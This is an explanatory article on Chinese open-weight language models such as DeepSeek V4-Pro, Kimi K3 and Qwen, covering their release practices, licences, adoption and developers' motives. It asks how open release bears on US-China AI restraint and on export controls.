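# Chinese open-weight AI models and the prospects for mutual restraint between China and the United States

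## What open-weight release and reciprocal restraint mean

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for anyone to download. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM) release many of their strongest language models this way. The leading American laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly keep their weights private and sell access to models that run on computers they control.

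Both China and the United States have laboratories at or near the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence at a given time, published or not. An agreement to hold back at the frontier would have to cover both open-weight and closed models. Whether China's open-weight releases would make such an agreement harder to define, monitor and keep depends on what others gain from published weights and on what exactly the two sides would be limiting.

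### Weights, parameters and compute

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as a process in which a program shows the network a very large number of examples and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The trained model uses these weights in everything it does. "Parameters" is a slightly wider term for everything the model learns in training, but most people use the two words interchangeably. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters.

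Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It grows with the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token.

That rule needs care with most large Chinese models, because of a design called mixture of experts. The network contains many sub-networks, the "experts", and a routing step picks a few of them for each token while the rest sit idle. DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, gives the larger V4 model, V4-Pro, a total of 1.6 trillion parameters, of which only 49 billion are active for any one token, and a training text of 33 trillion tokens. The estimate is then:

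6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give about 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations, some 33 times too many. (Both figures leave out post-training, the later stage in which developers refine the model.) The export rules that two Chinese ministries proposed in October 2026, in Announcement No. 48, include a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. The error would put V4-Pro well above that threshold, when the correct count is well below it.

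### One model by two routes

Users can download V4-Pro or access it through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's computers. DeepSeek's model card for V4 lists both options.

The user downloads the files from Hugging Face, a website where developers post models, under the MIT licence, which places almost no conditions on use. At four bits each, the model's 1.6 trillion numbers would take up about 800 gigabytes, so the whole model fits on an ordinary hard disk. Running it is much more expensive, because the chips normally have to keep all the experts in fast memory even though each token uses only a few. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. The user buys or rents that hardware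 and decides what the model is for. DeepSeek does not see the requests, and it cannot stop the user from fine-tuning the model, that is, training it further on examples of the user's choosing. A fairly small amount of such training can remove the refusals that a developer built in.

Through the API, a customer sends requests over the internet to DeepSeek's computers, which run the model and return the answers, so the customer never holds the weights. The provider pays for the computing and recovers the cost from its customers. Because every request passes through its machines, it can filter requests, keep records, or change the model for everybody overnight. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the social enterprise Concordia AI with Z.ai, lists gating access, monitoring use and rolling back a release as controls that a developer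 has with an API but loses by releasing the weights.

Many people use open-weight models through someone else's API. The American chip maker NVIDIA, for example, offers DeepSeek's V4-Pro as a trial service. NVIDIA supplies the chips, sets the terms and can switch the service off. DeepSeek can do none of this, although the weights are identical to the ones it released. "Open" therefore describes who may hold the weights, and one can infer little from it about how a particular user gets access to them.

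The routes differ most when someone wants to withdraw a model. Shivam recounts that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5, one of its newer models. Such an order can work when one company holds the weights, but nobody could carry it out for V4-Pro. Hugging Face could remove the files, which would deter casual users, but anyone who already had a copy could keep running it or post it elsewhere. Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never take them back.

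### Open-weight and open-source

Journalists, companies and officials often call these models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI. Under that definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make this possible, the developer must provide the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore lists DeepSeek's earlier R1 model as open-weight. It places release on a scale that runs from models no outsider can use, through access by app or API, to weights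 alone and then weights with data and code. Intermediate options exist, such as the gated release included in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which a developer gives weights only to approved parties under contract.

The parts left out of an open-weight release matter for relations between rivals. A foreign laboratory with V4-Pro's weights can run, study and build on the finished model, but it cannot repeat the training from the weights alone. The distinction between sharing a model and sharing how to make it is not sharp, though, because DeepSeek also published a long technical paper that explains part of how it designed and trained V4-Pro.

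Chinese official language adds to the confusion. In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for "open source and openness" in AI. Webster traces the phrase to a 2017 state plan, years before anyone argued about publishing language models. Webster thinks the phrase now refers to open weights but keeps some of its older, broader meaning.

A norm of openness is a shared expectation that developers publish weights and justify withholding them. A company may publish for years only because publishing suits it, so the difference between a norm and a habit becomes visible only when it stops. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that by mid-November 2026 Alibaba had released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without the weights. Under a norm, other developers and users would expect Alibaba to justify that decision,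 whereas it would owe no explanation if openness had only been a habit.

### When restraint is reciprocal

Restraint here means not doing something one could do. It is reciprocal when each side's limit depends on the other's, the limits are comparable, and each side can tell whether the other complies. Much restraint does not meet all three conditions.

Dependence is the easiest to overlook. Ding and Anderson report that in 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and gave it to selected organisations for defensive security work, and that the Chinese company Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it. Each company had a reason to act regardless of the other, because people could use its model to attack computer systems, although the timing makes the decisions look like an exchange. Unless a change of course by one company would alter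 what the other does, this is parallel caution rather than reciprocal restraint. It may do a great deal of good, but it gives neither side any influence over the other.

Limits on the two countries can be comparable without being identical, because the same rule may restrict one country much more than the other. If both banned the publication of weights for frontier models, American laboratories would give up little, since they mostly do not publish them anyway, while Chinese laboratories would lose their main way of reaching foreign users. If both capped training compute at a level that only American laboratories had reached, the cap would prevent those laboratories from training their next model but would not constrain Chinese ones for the time being. Each rule would seem a bad bargain to the side it restricted more.

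A side that cannot check whether the other is complying has to trust it, and if it suspects cheating, it has a motive to cheat too before it falls behind. Publishing weights is much easier to check than training a model. Anyone can see published weights within hours, but a training run takes place inside a data centre, and the resulting model may never leave it.

### Building a model and releasing it

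Restraint can take two forms. Release restraint means withholding a model or altering it before publication. Development restraint means delaying or forgoing the training of a more capable model, whether or not it would be published.

A laboratory can restrain its releases without slowing its development. If it trains a model stronger than anything it has released and keeps it private, its staff can still use the model, including to work on the code for its successor. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview comes close to this case, though selected outsiders did get access. Alibaba's decision on Qwen is a milder version, since it concerned the weights.

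A hypothetical laboratory could publish the weights of every model it has ever trained and then decide to train nothing stronger. Other people could keep adapting its existing models for good and bad purposes, but the laboratory itself would have stopped developing more capable ones. It would be restraining development but not release. An observer who judged this laboratory and the private one by their publications alone would probably think the private one cautious and the publishing one reckless, even though only the private one was still building more powerful systems.

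The two kinds of restraint also guard against different dangers. Withholding weights mainly protects against misuse by people who would remove the safeguards. It does little about a system that gets out of control inside the company that built it. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. Z.ai has a commercial interest in that judgement. But if it is right, a government worried mainly about loss of control would gain little from a promise to stop publishing weights, and would have to ask for limits on development.

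### How openness could hinder restraint, or help it

On the pessimistic view, open release makes it less clear what the two sides are limiting. A closed model stays with one company, while a published model soon has many modified versions, held by people whom no agreement between Washington and Beijing would bind. How serious this is depends on how far published models trail the frontier. DeepSeek-AI estimated that its own V4-Pro model was about three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a general lag of "only several months", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence ends before December 2025, gives less than a year. These comparisons can't include models that laboratories have kept entirely to themselves, so the true lag may be longer. If it stays under a year,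 a limit that covered only closed models would still leave much of the same capability available to anyone soon afterwards.

The optimistic view rests on a rival's ability to examine published weights. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims against the model's behaviour and attack the model with the same tools a criminal would use, which an API allows only in part. A government that fears what the other side has built can test the model instead of relying on rumour. That could calm both sides, because people who overestimate a rival tend to race harder. However, published weights show only the minimum a laboratory can do, since it may have kept more advanced work back.

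The question is pressing in late 2026 because China's government has proposed licensing the export of some of the technology that its companies now give away. Consultation on the draft ran until 15 November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). China and the United States have also begun a dialogue on advanced AI, which is due to cover testing methods and alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times article *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue has so far produced no agreed limit on development.

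## What Chinese developers have published and what they have kept back

Chinese companies had long been publishing language models, but the releases that worry US policymakers began with DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. R1 writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which makes it better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI had introduced models of this kind a few months earlier but kept their weights and training methods private. DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT licence, with a paper on how it had trained the model. It also published six smaller models trained on R1's outputs, a technique called distillation.

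### Larger models, released closer together

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K2 in July 2025. According to The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek*, K2 has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, its training compute was about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the estimate for DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

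The pace of releases picked up in 2026. According to its release log, Alibaba's Qwen team released a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 in February. DeepSeek released its V4 models in April. Three of the strongest open-weight models yet then appeared within weeks of each other. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max on 12 August, and Z.ai released those of GLM-5.3 the same month. Moonshot later trained K3 further and published the improved model, K3.1 Pro, on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

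Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max ten days after it began selling API access to the model, and Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro after twelve.

Other companies also publish models, including MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, and Xiaomi, a phone maker whose models are called MiMo. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, found in October that no model from DeepSeek, Xiaomi or Z.ai exceeded two trillion parameters, although each had one near or above one trillion.

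The table lists some of the main releases, with Alibaba's closed November model for comparison. The developers of the published models all withheld their training data and most of their training code, so the last column lists only what else they are known to have withheld.

| Model and developer | Weights published | Total parameters | Active per token | Licence | Also kept private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
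| R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | MIT | – |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Modified MIT | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (Alibaba) | February 2026 | 397 billion | 17 billion | Apache 2.0 | Qwen3.5-Omni, a related model |
| V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | MIT | – |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 27 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Custom | – |
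| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 12 August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | Custom | Image and video input, some other features |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 4 November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Custom | A version with stronger cyber skills |
| Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | Not published | 2.4 trillion | 71 billion | Proprietary | The weights |

### What comes with the weights

According to ChinaTalk, the missing training material includes both the text itself and the preprocessing pipelines, the software that turns raw text into training data. Beyond that, companies differ a good deal in how much they explain.

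Moonshot has shared a fair amount about K3. It published a 47-page technical report on its training techniques and the difficulties it met. It also released some of its infrastructure, including code that speeds up the model's calculations and tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). A rival laboratory gets the model and could also learn something about how to build one like it.

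Alibaba released less with Qwen3.8-Max. When the weights came out, it had not published a technical report or disclosed its training data or methods, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The downloadable model also does less than the hosted version Alibaba sells. It reads only text and doesn't let users turn off its step-by-step reasoning, whereas the hosted version also accepts images and video. Qwen's model card lists a standard context length (the amount of text the model can handle at once) of about 262,000 tokens, which users can extend to about a million. The hosted version offers a million by default.

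Licences have become more restrictive as well. R1 and V4-Pro carry the MIT licence, so anyone may sell access to them. Under the K3 licence, a company that offers models as a service and has annual revenue above $20 million must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Alibaba set a similar condition for Qwen3.8-Max, with a threshold of $50 million, but released the smaller Qwen3.8-27B under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (eWeek, *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*). These terms give Moonshot and Alibaba a legal power over large cloud companies that DeepSeek does not have over NVIDIA. They do not stop anyone willing to ignore a licence, including most of the people a safety agreement would be meant to restrain.

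Safety test results are another gap. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in October that leading Chinese developers had published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 released models, or about 31, according to Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*. The percentage may overstate the gap, since the 857 probably include many small variants that nobody would test separately. Even so, outsiders are left to do much of the testing themselves.

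### The models that stayed closed

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has released smaller models, but it sells access to its flagship Doubao models and has never published their weights. Any account of Chinese AI based only on downloadable models will therefore miss the best work of one of the country's largest developers.

Alibaba has published hundreds of models but has usually kept the largest ones closed. Its top-tier Max line began in January 2025 as a closed product. InfoCity's *Alibaba выпустила предварительную версию ИИ-модели Qwen3-Max с 1 трлн. параметров* (2025) noted that developers could use the trillion-parameter preview of Qwen3-Max, which appeared that September, only through a paid API or Alibaba's own services. Alibaba released the weights of a much smaller model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, the same month.

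In the spring of 2026 Alibaba seemed to be keeping more of its models closed. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) counted three closed releases within three days: an image generator, the multimodal Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6-Plus, a model for agents. Alibaba had already stopped publishing the weights of its WAN video models. It had published versions 2.1 and 2.2 with full weights, and people had downloaded them more than 30 million times, but it offered versions 2.5 to 2.7 only as a service. Alibaba said it would keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes", and later in April it published two Qwen3.6 models of 27 and 35 billion parameters.

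Qwen3.8-Max was therefore a departure from Alibaba's usual practice, and the first Max model that anyone could download. Alibaba kept the weights of the next one, Qwen4-Max, closed and launched it on 16 November through its API and its own apps. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasted it with earlier Qwen flagships, which makes the decision look like a sharper break than it was. Jordamøn dates the first closed flagship to September 2025, but it came earlier if one counts the Max line from its beginning.

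Alibaba had not released the weights of Qwen4-Max by 4 December, 18 days after launch. So short a delay would prove little by itself, but Alibaba's launch post did not mention releasing them, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), whereas Moonshot had promised the K3 and K3.1 Pro weights when it launched those models. Alibaba's press release promised only smaller open-weight models from the series, without names or dates, as TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) reported. The first of these, Qwen4-35B-A3B, came out on 4 December, according to 东方财富网's *阿里开源Qwen4中等尺寸模型* (2026). It has 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, and a compressed version runs on a single graphics card. Alibaba has thus returned to its April approach of selling the large model and giving away a small one.

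Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, but in November anyone could still download a leading Chinese model of similar ability, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. In Alibaba's own tests, Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, and K3.1 Pro scored 75.5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Stan gives Qwen4-Max 48.5 and K3.1 Pro 67.2.

### What the adoption figures count

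The largest download figure in circulation comes from China's industry ministry. In July 2026, ministry official Wang Weiming told reporters that Chinese open-source AI models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). The Global Times, a state newspaper, does not report which websites the ministry included or how it counted downloads. The figure cannot be a count of users because it exceeds the world's population.

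Alibaba itself makes a narrower claim of more than 3 billion downloads of over 460 Qwen models from Hugging Face and ModelScope, a similar site that Alibaba runs. It also counts more than 300,000 derivative models, which can range from seriously retrained models to compressed copies. On Hugging Face alone, Qwen passed one billion downloads by January 2026 and overtook Meta's Llama as the site's most downloaded family, according to Jordamøn. Hugging Face's figures are better for comparing developers because the site counts everyone's downloads in the same way. However, they leave out downloads from ModelScope, which many Chinese users need because they cannot reach Hugging Face.

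Download counts overstate how much a model is used. Downloads are usually requested by programs, and the same program may request a model many times. A company that starts a new cloud server each morning may download the same model each time, and automated software tests may do so whenever a programmer changes a line of code. People may also download several models and never open most of them. The counts for small models are inflated most, because these models are quick to download and run on ordinary machines.

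For the largest models, download counts can instead understate use. At one point Hugging Face showed only 978 downloads in the previous month for Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Few people have the hardware to run it, but one of those downloads could have gone to a hosting company with thousands of customers. The models that matter most for an agreement about the frontier may therefore have the lowest download counts.

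Token counts, which measure how much text a model processes, track actual use more closely. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many models, can count the tokens each model processes. The Indian Express cites unspecified data under which US businesses account for 30 to 46% of enterprise token use of Chinese open-weight models through gateways such as OpenRouter. If that is right, many American companies use these models for paid work. The figure excludes companies that run the models on their own computers, and customers who choose a gateway may be unusually sensitive to price.

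American cloud companies also offer Chinese models. Amazon made GLM-5.3 available on its Bedrock service in October, and Microsoft had earlier added R1 to Azure, according to Global Times (2026). Their availability doesn't show how many customers chose them. Some important uses would barely register in any count. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta had used Qwen, alongside other models, in training one of its own systems, for which Meta would have needed to download Qwen only once.

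Chinese models are the most downloaded open-weight models, and some American companies rely on them, but nobody has a good estimate of their share of the world's AI use.

### How far behind the frontier

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. This is within the lag of three to six months that DeepSeek gave for V4-Pro, although Epoch's estimate covers open models from every country.

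The four-month figure is an average, and the differences between tasks are large. Moonshot's published results for K3.1 Pro, reproduced in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, give it 65.7 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On a version of that benchmark for scientific work, K3.1 Pro scored 38.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1. Developers also report conflicting results. Moonshot put Opus 5.5 slightly ahead of its own model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Alibaba's published charts for Qwen4-Max put the Kimi model well ahead of Opus 5.5.

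Evidence from users is slightly less favorable to Moonshot. K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, which draws on more than 17,500 real sessions in which people give AI agents long tasks. The ranking uses signals such as complaints and failed commands, which a developer would find harder to prepare for than a published test.

The lag is short given how much less computing power Chinese developers have. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's estimates, put the largest training runs for released Chinese models at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP as of October.

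### A norm, or strategies that coincided

Chinese developers seem to release or withhold their strongest models as suits each company, rather than follow a norm of openness that would usually lead them to publish even when they would rather not. ByteDance has always kept its flagships closed. Alibaba has opened only one Max model since the line began, and it kept the next one closed. When Alibaba stopped publishing its video models, over 100 developers who clearly expected openness backed a public request for the WAN 2.5 weights, but the weights did not appear.

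DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, however, have repeatedly published their leading models, and Moonshot has promised releases in advance and kept those promises. Alibaba has continued to release small models even in its more closed periods, and it made a point of announcing that more were coming when it launched Qwen4-Max. It may believe that developers would resent getting nothing. If so, there is a weak norm of releasing small models, which leaves companies free to keep their best ones private.

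Alibaba's behaviour in August fits either account. It previewed Qwen3.8-Max only days after Moonshot made K3 available, and it may have opened the weights because others expected it to or because it did not want to lose users to a rival. Its decision in November is more informative, because it did not open the weights of Qwen4-Max despite facing much the same pressure as in the summer. Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro less than two weeks before Qwen4-Max appeared.

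The comparison is imperfect because China's government proposed its export rules in between. Both models exceed the draft's two-trillion-parameter threshold. Moonshot published anyway, but K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of a model that was already public. Alibaba had redesigned important parts of Qwen4-Max, so it had more new technology to reveal, and worry about the rules may have pushed it towards keeping the model closed. If so, the norm was still weak, since a draft regulation was enough to override it.

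Several companies' strategies therefore seem to have coincided for a few months in mid-2026, alongside a weaker expectation that every company will publish something. Openness near the frontier now depends heavily on Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, any of which could keep its next model private without breaking a rule that Chinese developers have consistently followed.

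## Why Chinese developers publish their weights

Training a large model is expensive, so a company that gives the result away must expect something in return. Observers of Chinese AI attribute six main motives to the developers: getting foreign developers to build on Chinese models, earning a reputation among researchers, easing a shortage of chips, reassuring users abroad, undercutting closed rivals, and pleasing the Chinese government. A company can have several of these motives at once, and they have different implications for mutual restraint. A developer that publishes because it has too few chips to serve its users might stop once it had enough, whereas one that publishes to reassure foreign customers would have to keep publishing.

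DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has explained at length why the company publishes its weights. The best evidence of motive at Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai is what the companies do, so most claims about their motives are inferences.

### What Liang Wenfeng has said

Before DeepSeek, Liang's main business was High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by mathematical models. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of a July 2024 interview with him, describes DeepSeek as funded entirely by High-Flyer, with no plans to raise more money. Liang said DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing its code and papers. He thought any advantage from keeping a model closed would be short-lived, because OpenAI's secrecy would not stop others from catching up. He believed DeepSeek's lasting value lay in its staff and what they knew. *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?*, an article from the University of Technology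 Sydney, quotes him calling open-sourcing "more of a cultural behaviour than a business one".

DeepSeek later raised outside money. The Low Down, a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, reports that it completed its first outside round in May 2026, for 50 billion yuan, of which Liang put in 40% himself. He spoke to investors online for four hours, and accounts of the meeting leaked in July. iFeng's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026) gives 52 of his remarks and warns that some wording may differ slightly from the original. The Low Down translated its version from an unofficial recording that Liang has not confirmed. He probably said most of what they attribute to him, since ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* relays reports that the leak angered him enough to pause a new funding round.

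Individual words in the transcript are less reliable. Wu (2026), in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, annotates a version in which Liang counts "not open-sourcing" as restraint. Wu suspects a transcription error, and in iFeng's version Liang says that open source is part of DeepSeek's restraint. By "restraint" he means passing up income rather than holding back the technology. The aim is to improve the odds of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could do the full range of mental work that people do.

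Liang told the investors that publishing reduces DeepSeek's profit somewhat but makes its staff more committed. He also thought openness made commercial sense. An ordinary software company might have a market of a few billion dollars a year, which it would lose by giving its product away. But AI could eventually account for a tenth of the world's economic output, and he thought any company that tried to keep all of that for itself would be left behind. He said DeepSeek would probably keep its most advanced models open, according to *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, a Reuters report in The Standard.

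Founders don't usually tell investors that they plan to give up profit, so this pitch is more believable than most. It also matches what Liang said in 2024, although DeepSeek's finances had changed a lot since then. But Liang was supplying much of the money himself, so he risked little by being frank.

### Talent and reputation

The motive Liang states most plainly is keeping his staff. Researchers gain standing when other people use their work, and much less when their employer keeps it secret. In 2024 he said that technical people get a real sense of achievement from having others follow them. In 2026 he told investors that the team's stability was the one thing he could not compromise on, and that losing it was a very large risk.

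DeepSeek has other ways to keep people. Its researchers rarely work overtime and spend at least half their time on projects they choose, according to ChinaTalk. The new money also helps, and Liang said it had greatly reduced the risk to the team. If retention were the only reason to publish, the case for openness should have weakened then, but he told the same investors that the best models would probably stay open.

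ByteDance keeps its flagship models closed and is still one of China's largest AI developers, so a company can evidently hire good researchers without publishing the weights of its best models. Publishing may matter more for recruiting at a smaller company that cannot match ByteDance's pay.

The desire for reputation explains openness in general better than it explains the release of weights. Researchers can become famous through a paper, and a company could publish its methods while keeping the model private. Releasing weights also lets other people check that the method works and build on the result, but a laboratory that had to stop releasing them could keep much of the reputational benefit by writing good papers. Replacing weights with papers would not obviously help restraint, since a rival may learn more about training its own model from a detailed paper than from the weights.

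### Getting others to build on Chinese models

One motive for publishing weights is to grow an "ecosystem", which is everything other people build around a company's product, such as tools, adapted versions and trained staff. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's goal was "advancing the technological frontier to drive ecosystem growth" (Fortune, 2025).

Suppose a foreign company fine-tunes a Qwen model on its own records and writes software around it. Its engineers learn how the model behaves and which instructions work best. The company can then switch to the next Qwen model more easily than it can start again with another model family, and Alibaba may be able to sell it a larger model or cloud computing. If enough companies do the same, technical conventions that began in China become standards elsewhere.

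A developer with this aim would publish models that many people can run, under permissive licences, and keep doing so after reaching the frontier. Alibaba, with its free small Qwen models, comes closest. But building on Qwen does not tie a company to Alibaba for long, because the company can download another open-weight model or use a hosting service that offers many models through similar interfaces. Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in downloads and could lose its lead in the same way.

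DeepSeek seems less interested in an ecosystem than Liang's 2024 remark suggests. One investor asked him how many partners could reproduce DeepSeek's models, and whether other companies would build specialised models on them. In The Low Down's translation, Liang replied that the shortage of trained people would soon ease and that China had too many companies building large models. He may have answered only the part of a long question that interested him, but someone who published weights mainly to build an ecosystem would probably have had an answer ready for the rest.

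According to ChinaTalk, Liang said that DeepSeek buys Huawei's AI chips mainly to support a Chinese hardware ecosystem, and he expects NVIDIA to lose the advantage it gets from CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program its chips. Open-weight models that ran well on Huawei chips would give hosting companies abroad a reason to consider buying them. That would benefit China, though Huawei would gain more than DeepSeek.

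### Pressure on prices

Once a model's weights are public, any company with enough chips can sell access to it. These companies compete, and the price falls towards the cost of running the model. A closed laboratory that wants to recover its training costs has to persuade customers to pay more than that.

It is harder to establish whether Chinese developers publish in order to cause this. In 2024, after DeepSeek's V2 model set off a price war among Chinese companies, Liang said "We never intended to be a disruptor", according to a translation on MR Online. In 2026 he acknowledged that price cuts were bad for competitors but attributed DeepSeek's low prices to efficient design. In ChinaTalk's interpretation, he expects China to become the world's "token factory", making AI cheap as it did many manufactured goods. He may welcome the effect on closed rivals even if he did not publish to cause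 it.

Cheap hosting also threatens the developer that published the model. Liang told investors that open source does not hurt DeepSeek's business as long as the company wants only a reasonable profit. In his view, start-ups are too small to host such models well and large companies find the work hard to organise, which leaves a "sweet point" for a company of DeepSeek's size. He said DeepSeek publishes the same model it runs for its customers, so it has to attract them through cost and service.

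DeepSeek's revenue gives this some support. Its largest source is business customers, and ChinaTalk infers that they must be paying for the API, because anyone can run the models on their own machines for free. Liang spoke hypothetically of earning a few hundred million dollars from businesses this year, and thought that API sales alone could support a listed company if technical progress stopped.

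Moonshot and Alibaba behave as though rival hosts were a real threat. Their licences for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max require large hosting companies to negotiate terms, which would be unnecessary if those companies could not compete. Amazon already hosts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and sells access to it. According to ChinaTalk's October analysis, Chinese companies gained worldwide adoption but gave up revenue. Liang's argument about the size of the AI market doesn't settle whether rival hosts are a threat, because the company that published a model may earn little even from an enormous market.

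Publishing weights to push prices down makes most sense for a company that is behind. Customers would not pay a premium for its model anyway, so it loses little and can reduce what the leaders earn. A company with the best model would give up its own premium by publishing. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed is consistent with this, although Moonshot had just published a model of similar ability.

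### The shortage of chips

Liang calls computing power DeepSeek's biggest constraint, but his published remarks give other reasons for openness. The claim that Chinese companies publish their weights because they lack chips is therefore an inference. It is easy to overstate because developers use chips both to train models and to run them.

Developers use chips for training, including the experiments that lead up to it, and for inference, which is running the finished model for users. Each new user adds to the inference work, and a chip being used for inference is not available for training.

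An imaginary developer has 20,000 chips and needs 12,000 of them to serve its users. If it keeps its model closed, it has 8,000 chips left for training. If it publishes the weights and outside hosts serve half of its users, it needs only 6,000 chips for inference and has 14,000 for training. But it still has only 20,000 chips in total. If training its next model takes 50,000, outside hosting does not help, because the hosts are using their chips to run the old model for their own customers.

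So publishing does not give a developer more computing power. At most, it saves the developer from moving chips from training to inference, and only for users it would otherwise have served. The developer could also have avoided moving chips by turning those users away or charging them more. According to Liang, DeepSeek once set a high price for a model because it feared too much demand, and later cut the price to a quarter of that. Outside hosts also keep what customers pay them, unless the licence gives the developer a share.

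Until recently Chinese companies had a better option: renting chips abroad. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to them, and in May the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the restriction covers their subsidiaries in other countries. The rules on renting were less clear. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the chips appeared to be free to rent time on them in data centres abroad, particularly in Southeast Asia. Companies can use rented chips to train new models, which they cannot do with chips that belong to an independent host.

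BIS restricted this practice with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows, or has reason to know, that the data centre gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates to about 750 of NVIDIA's H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that share work count as one. Data centres already above the limit must get a licence by 17 February 2027. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a data centre that later exceeds the limit needs permission even for chips it has already installed.

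The consequences for a Chinese developer depend on who controls the computing:

- If the developer rents several thousand chips in Malaysia to train a model, the data centre needs a licence.
- If it rents the same chips to run its own API for European customers, the data centre still needs a licence, because a Chinese company is using the computing.
- If a French company downloads the developer's weights and sells access to European customers, the developer receives no computing power, and the rule does not appear to apply.

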